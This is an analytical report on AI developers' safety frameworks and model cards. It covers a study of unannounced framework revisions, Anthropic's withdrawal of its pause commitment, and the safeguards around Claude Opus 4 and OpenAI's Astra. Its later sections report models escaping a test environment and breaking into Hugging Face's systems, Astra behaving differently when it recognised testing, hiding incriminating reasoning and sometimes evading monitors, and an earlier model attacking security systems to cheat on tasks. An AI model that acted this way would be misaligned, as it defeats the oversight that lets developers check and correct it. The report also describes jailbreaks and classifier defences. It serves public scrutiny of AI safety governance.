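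Samadi compared eight release documents from four developers and argued that length "can create its own opacity". On this view, a good card lets an outsider follow the steps from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. In its report on Muse Spark, one of Samadi's examples, Meta said that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Readers can see that this conclusion depends on how well the safeguards work, so they can disagree with it.

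Model cards are hard to compare because developers name their sections differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined documents on five leading models as well as its 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names. Developers described how to use a model under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licenses under eight. A customer who wants to compare the permitted uses of ten models can't just look up the same section in each card, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a missing heading means the information is missing or is somewhere else.

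The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because sections with different headings can contain the same facts. Most of the cards also came from a public website rather than from the largest developers. But the contents vary too. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and that when they report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. As a result, two cards can each present dozens of scores, almost none of which can be compared directly.

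*AI Transparency Atlas* tried to solve this with software. Three language models read the search results for each of 50 models and voted on whether they covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or omitted it. The whole exercise cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80 percent, among the highest, although it belonged to a low-scoring group in the transparency index, which uses different questions.

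The same study proposed a core of 20 to 30 facts that every important model's card should contain, in a machine-readable format. A common form would make omissions easier to see. If it had required the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, Google would have had to leave that field blank on April 16, 2025, or explain why it had nothing to enter. The form wouldn't make the tests themselves comparable, though, and companies could fill it with generalities.

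## How companies rewrite their safety frameworks

When a company revises its safety framework, it can strengthen, weaken or drop a commitment. Readers can find these changes by comparing the old and new versions line by line, or they can rely on the company's own summary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those summaries leave out. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had revised theirs, producing 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced every commitment through 12 of those pairs.

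### What counts as a change

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether the company writes "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer version to each commitment in the older one, then looked for additions. Rewording and renumbering don't count. A change is *material* if it alters at least one of six dimensions.

| Dimension | Example |
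|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework stops covering models that only match the most capable ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind drops the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Actor | xAI drops a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
| Strength of obligation | A safety argument that "will be updated" becomes one that "may be updated" |
| Extent of disclosure | A company that promised full test results now promises a summary (invented) |
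| Consequence | Meta may now release a high-risk model if safeguards lower the risk enough |

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account had to be published by the company, so an employee's personal blog post didn't count. If the company published no account, Zhu coded the change as *no changelog*. Every other material change got one of three codes.

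A change is *announced* if the account identifies it and its direction. Meta did this when it wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

A change is *partially announced* if the company mentions the affected commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what changed or in which direction. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence".

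A change is *silent* if the company's published account of its revisions doesn't identify it at all. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In 2025 it kept only a clause that lets it decide when to use outside testers, and it didn't mention the change in any of its twelve changelog items.

The silent revision rate has two forms:

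strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate counts a vague mention of a change as no mention, and the lenient rate counts it as a full mention. The difference between the two rates is the share of changes that the company mentioned vaguely.

### Anthropic's largest revision, counted

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic announced 28 of the changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27.

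strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 67 percent

lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 31 percent

One partially announced change concerned when Anthropic must assess a model thoroughly. Version 2.2 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced that it would now publish a risk report every three to six months, but did not announce that it had removed the fourfold trigger. One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In another, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without saying in the account where they had gone.

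Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to record the differences between versions in its changelog. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling it "a comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to the announcement. For version 2.0, in 2024, Anthropic described eleven changes under separate headings.

### The pooled results

Eight of the twelve traced pairs came with an account from the company. The other four were all xAI's.

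| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
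| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Companies failed to identify 64 percent of material changes on the strict reading and 30 percent on the lenient one. Two revisions by Anthropic and one by Meta account for 246 of the 392 changes, so the pooled rates depend heavily on those three revisions. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text, because a single vague sentence in an announcement can cover several commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

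Of the 306 changes companies made to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated them. The 230 include 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and without those the share is 70 percent. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision alone. If these additions are included, the 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes.

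A company can weaken a commitment without increasing risk. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its thorough assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. If that was right, the longer interval may have made the tests more informative.

Other changes make a promise harder to check. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", so an outsider can no longer show that a model has reached the threshold. Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

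Companies also fail to identify changes that improve their frameworks. Of the 252 changes they failed to identify on the strict reading, 130 were weakenings, 94 were new commitments and 28 were strengthenings. If companies wanted only to look good, they would presumably have claimed credit for more of the 122 new commitments and strengthenings.

### Redlines, changelogs and no account at all

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published one for five revisions of its policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all of them visible in the redline. Someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed one of the changes and found only a vague description of another. But a redline shows only the wording that changed, and Anthropic never stated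 whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the commitment. A redline of version 3.0 would have been of limited use because almost all of the text was new.

Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change and its direction. Redlines aside, there is little evidence that lists work better than prose. The strict rate was 61 percent for companies that itemized their changes and 70 percent for those that described them in prose. With only eight pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The rate tended to be lower where companies listed more items (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), but when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation shrank to −0.13. A better argument for lists is that readers can check them against the text, which is much harder to do with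 a general statement about themes.

Since January 2026, California has required companies to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks, but they can comply without listing the changes. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show any effect of the law.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The first, in February 2025, made one material change. The next three made 34, 9 and 44. In June 2026, for example, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could lie on MASK, a test of honesty, and substituted a general standard for acceptable risk. Because there was no account to compare with the text, Zhu calculated no rate for xAI and left its 88 changes out of the pooled figures. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. If all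 88 counted as silent, the pooled strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 percent.

Some changes come without a new version number. Zhu found nine files that a company had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that covered fewer models and was still called version 1.1.

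### Do companies play down the weakenings?

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) but only 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu sees this as a sign of decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense. An organization that depends on outside approval has reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and notes that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

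The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading. Companies left 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings entirely unmentioned, a difference well within chance. But they were vague about 37 percent of weakenings, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings, so they were less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening than that it was a strengthening.

The rival explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She argued that specialization keeps every part of an organization from seeing the whole, an effect she called structural secrecy. By this account, the person who writes a changelog knows the themes of a revision but misses many details. Zhu accepts that this could explain why companies mentioned a third of all changes only vaguely, but argues that it doesn't explain why they would disclose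 weakenings less well than strengthenings.

Zhu's coding rules could produce a gap between how fully stronger and weaker commitments are announced, even when a company isn't playing anything down. Suppose a company writes that it has strengthened its testing requirements, when eight commitments on testing became stronger and two became weaker. The eight count as announced, but the two count as only partially announced because the company stated the wrong direction for them. This could happen if the author sincerely believed the revision was an improvement and overlooked the exceptions.

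Anthropic's first revision gives this explanation some support. In that changelog the company openly described several requirements as "less prescriptive", so the stated theme was loosening. This time strengthenings went unidentified more often than weakenings (60 percent against 45 percent), although there were only ten strengthenings. Companies also announced some of their most controversial weakenings, including Meta's change on releasing high-risk models. But journalists would have found these changes anyway, so hiding them would have gained the companies little.

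Some of the wording fits decoupling better. Describing a threshold that has lost its number as "sharpened" makes the change sound better than it was, whereas an author who was merely missing details should sometimes make a change sound worse. The counts are inconclusive. By the usual significance test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the test treats the 241 changes as independent when they come from eight documents. The gap ran the same way in seven of the eight pairs, but four of the pairs contained four strengthenings or fewer. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the two percentages were nearly equal, at 77 and 75.

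Earlier drafts of the changelogs would be better evidence, especially if they showed someone replacing a plain description with a vague one. Whatever the cause, a vague account lets a company loosen a promise and keep the approval that the promise earned.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently. A Claude model coded the 710 commitments and additions first. Zhu reviewed 244 of these individually, ran the model over the whole set three more times, and re-examined 249 where at least one new run disagreed with the existing codes.

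Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed materially and in which direction. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores fall below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. Every coder except Zhu was a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and models from the same family may make the same errors.

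The strict rate fell only from 67 percent to 64 after the re-examination, while the lenient rate fell from 53 percent to 30, so the lenient rate depends much more on how a coder reads a vague sentence. No comparable figure exists for banks, drug makers or privacy policies, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. Zhu has published the codes with the quotations they are based on, so anyone who disagrees with a judgment can change it and recalculate the rates.

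### Safeguards that depend on rivals

One disputable judgment concerns a clause that OpenAI added to its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. Under this clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

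The reasoning is that strict safeguards prevent less harm once another company has made the same dangerous capability freely available. The conditions are more specific than most commitments in these frameworks, and the public acknowledgment would give outsiders something to check. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk would grow. Two companies with such clauses could also each cite the other's behavior as a reason to relax its safeguards, although the third condition is meant to prevent this.

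Zhu codes the clause as "announced" because OpenAI refers to it in item 11 of its changelog. But OpenAI says there that it will "outline our approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system. Someone who read only the changelog would not learn that this approach includes lowering the safeguards, so "partially announced" seems the better code under Zhu's own rules.

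Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. According to GovAI, the clause in the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. None of the eleven headings in that version's changelog entry covers this change.

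### Anthropic drops the pause

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It loosened this commitment in version 2.0. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and two executives could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu codes that change as silent. Until version 3.0, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company had in place.

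Version 3.0 has no general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying its models in two situations, both involving AI that could compress two years of progress in AI research into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor with such a model is close behind and cannot make a strong safety argument.

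As GovAI points out, this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals had none. It now starts with modest ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it is far ahead. It kept its existing safeguards but gave up protection against future models. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but it doesn't promise to achieve this alone. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

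Zhu counts the end of the pause commitment as announced. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and explained at length why the old ones were hard to keep, but it did not use the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, put it most plainly in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He was writing in a personal capacity, so under Zhu's rules the essay is not part of the company's account.

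### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the level of danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. In the announcement, Anthropic also cited three practical difficulties.

The first problem was that Anthropic's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A company that paused on evidence like this would have had trouble persuading others to pause too.

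The second was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND's conclusion that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

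Karnofsky's essay also argues that Anthropic's safety policy discouraged candid risk assessment inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short. He didn't think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but he expected it to assess risk more candidly once a bad result no longer had such damaging consequences.

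Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic had not left the promise in place and then used the escape clause when the time came. He thought this would have taught other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and that nobody would react. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to an ongoing dispute with the Pentagon. But Karnofsky wrote that he had started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the release.

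### The critics' case

Critics object mainly that other people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi collected some of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that Anthropic gained a great deal from this impression because it made working there acceptable to people who worried about AI.

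Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Hubinger later said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. thezvi took much the same view, and said admitting the change in advance was better than breaking the commitment quietly or rewriting it just before a release.

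Other critics are more concerned about the revision's future effects. GovAI argued that the pause commitment had discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have been a visible breach. A risk report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and releases the model anyway is unlikely to cause the same reaction as a breach. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, welcomed the new reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits justifies one small step after another. Competitors could also copy the looser commitments without the reports meant to make up for them. GovAI nonetheless came to see the revision more favorably after studying it, because it considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment nobody will keep.

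### Honest revision or ceremony?

If Anthropic would never have paused, its promise to do so was symbolic in at least that respect, because it earned trust without changing what the company would have done. Karnofsky came close to conceding this when he wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. GovAI's researchers had already thought a pause unlikely. But Karnofsky wanted the commitment removed, which gave him a reason to see it as symbolic, and some employees had told Habryka that they were ready to pause. Anthropic never had to decide whether to pause, so outsiders can't know what it would have done.

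The promise was at least partly substantive, since by Karnofsky's account it affected daily work. It helped produce the safeguards that Anthropic introduced in 2025, but it also pressured staff to conclude that models were below the next threshold. The safeguards probably reduced risk, while the pressure could have increased it. A substantive promise can therefore still do harm if its penalty is so severe that people avoid finding out whether it applies.

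Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than the likely alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper and judged each model to be just short of the threshold, and outsiders would have been unlikely to notice. Because the withdrawal was public, legislators who had been counting on companies to stop voluntarily now know that the company best known for promising to stop will not. Karnofsky agreed, writing that "we can't leave this up to the companies" is a true message for regulators to receive.

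But openness isn't strong evidence of good faith here. It hurt Anthropic's reputation, but in return the company escaped an obligation that might have stopped its work within two years. Its openness was also uneven, since it explained the general shift at length but left readers to find most of the 86 changes themselves.

The commitments that replaced the pause are harder to test. Both depend on Anthropic's own judgment of how capable and careful its competitors are. Outsiders can't check that judgment or enforce the commitments. The company has been more open about later revisions. It changed the policy four more times by July 2026 and published a redline each time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

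Readers also have reason to expect less of other promises that no model has yet triggered. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that if a model reaches the highest capability level, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it also says that it expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches that level.

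## When a published threshold was reached: Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had a new model come close enough to a published threshold that the company added costly safeguards. Anthropic did so in May 2025 because Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did so in August 2026 because of the hacking ability of a model called Astra. These are the strongest candidates for disclosures that changed what a company did. Each company had published its policy beforehand and had a commercial reason to release the model quickly and cheaply.

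### Anthropic turns on its stronger safeguards

Anthropic's policy in 2025 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

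The second condition applied. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. It described the new safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 after more testing. But by Anthropic's own account, its policy required ASL-3 for a model it could not clear, so the safeguards were closer to compliance than to a voluntary measure. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, did not come near the threshold in Anthropic's tests.

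Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main new safeguard, a set of classifiers. These language models read users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about weapons. To train them, staff wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold covers four kinds.

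Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model past its restrictions on many different questions. It worried most about those that still produce detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps over a long time and an attacker gains little from tricking the model once. The company also used slower, more powerful software to search past conversations for jailbreaks, paid outsiders to report them, and exempted some vetted customers from the blocking.

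Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Some required two people to authorize access to the weights. Others limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, since the weights are a very large file and a slow transfer gives staff time to notice it.

Anthropic called the extra computation the classifiers required "moderate" and warned that they would sometimes block legitimate requests. Its announcement gave no figure for either and didn't mention any delay to the launch. The safeguards were therefore costly in the sense of the seven tests, but outsiders can't tell how costly. The safeguards probably made misuse harder. Outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

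### A security standard narrowed the week before

ASL-3 required protection against theft as well as misuse, and Anthropic narrowed the theft requirement about a week before announcing that Opus 4 met it. The standard had covered employees who might try to steal the weights, but the change excluded those with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic considered the change minor but did not explain which systems it meant, so the exception could apply to a few specialists or to much of the technical staff.

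Anthropic argued that model theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, presumably because amateurs are unlikely to steal a model. Critics replied that someone else might steal it for its commercial value, and it could then spread to anyone. They also said that criminals often break into companies through hijacked employee accounts. If so, a company that can't stop its own staff from taking the model's weights may not be able to stop outsiders either.

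The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach until it changed the rule. There are innocent explanations too. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, or a late security review may have exposed a gap that staff covered with temporary fixes. The company listed the change on its website and published a redline, which is how critics found it within days. The redline showed what had changed but not whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

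So the same policy may have been substantive on misuse, where Anthropic built something new to meet it, and less so on security, where the company changed the requirement just before it applied.

### What OpenAI had promised to do

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

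The halt is less strict than it sounds. It lasts until OpenAI specifies its standards, which could mean writing them down rather than meeting them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and under the framework it should try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the weights, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not yet meet these requirements and continued the others.

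Someone who took "halt further development" literally would have expected more than OpenAI's partial pause. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified Astra as critical, and that it had published a list of controls the same day. On that reading, the promised halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. That fairly describes the requirement for safeguards during development, and the partial pause fits it reasonably well.

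### How much the threshold added

OpenAI was already slowing down. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Together with a later post, it lets readers separate some of the effects of the incident from those of the threshold.

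| Measure | What prompted it, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Pause in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in some training of its latest models | Hugging Face incident |
| Hold on its largest planned training run | Both, plus a wish for better evidence that its models behave as intended |
| Strictest security level for work involving Astra | Astra's possible critical rating |
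| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, not only training and tests | Astra's possible critical rating |

The threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause, which is the only part of the slowdown with a stated length. OpenAI described the pause on August 18 as though it had ended, so it must have begun by about August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

The last two measures are better evidence that the framework affected conduct, because OpenAI named the threshold as the reason for them and gave a date for the extra monitoring. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not meet the new security standard. The monitoring also required substantial computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of that used by the work it covered, though much of this monitoring would have happened without the threshold.

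OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date. If it had planned to launch in late August, the threshold delayed the release by about a week. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, but pausing that run did not delay this release because it was for future versions of Astra.

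Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which needn't mean a fixed delay. By that measure, the length of the pause matters less than whether the safeguards were good enough on September 3.

### The published case for release

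On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was critical and said that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It published the detailed evidence two days later, at launch, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The evidence of danger is strong. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

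Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. It instead chose the stricter classification, which is some evidence that it was not interpreting the threshold to suit itself.

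OpenAI tested the safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find some that produced help with attacks, and the company added defenses against them. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did.

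Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. One reason for caution is that a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning suggested such recognition in 8.8 percent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

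The least reassuring finding concerns the monitoring that OpenAI had just expanded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer security rules overall. But the monitors are supposed to catch the model when it does misbehave, and they became less dependable just as it became more dangerous.

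The published finding counted against OpenAI's own case, and the card has far more usable evidence than Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the card only summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI withheld partly because it could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group used the internal report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can see why Astra's abilities called for safeguards, but they can't fully trace how OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were enough.

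The restrictions also burdened users. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. Defenders with only standard access could do much less with the model. It completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92 percent under the special access that OpenAI planned to extend to approved defenders.

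### Mythos Preview: caution without a rule

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model even though its policy did not clearly require it to. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview private because of exploitation risks, but let selected organizations use it to secure their own software. The concern had a real basis. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

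By then version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had replaced the promise to pause with two narrower commitments, neither of which concerns hacking. Anthropic updated the policy on April 2, but said that neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. The restriction therefore looks like the company's own choice.

If Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, the restriction is evidence that its leaders were cautious, but not that the policy constrained them. It also makes other costly decisions weaker evidence of a substantive policy. In the worked example with invented numbers, a delay was strong evidence of such a policy because few companies would delay without one. Mythos shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a valuable model when no rule clearly requires it. If that is common, the Astra pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI's framework is substantive.

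A choice is also easier to reverse than a commitment. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. That may be true, but Anthropic had published no condition that the new version had to meet, so outsiders had nothing to check the decision against.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

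Public alarm does little to explain Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided to use stronger safeguards on its next top model after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose test results suggested that future models would soon be near the threshold. Alarm explains OpenAI's conduct much better. After the Hugging Face incident, many members of Congress wrote to the company for information, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The two measures it tied to Astra's rating support this, but the scrutiny also gave OpenAI more reason than usual to rate its next model cautiously.

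Employees were another source of pressure. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. This pressure and the framework could both explain the pause, since a published promise may bind a company because its staff will leave if it breaks the promise.

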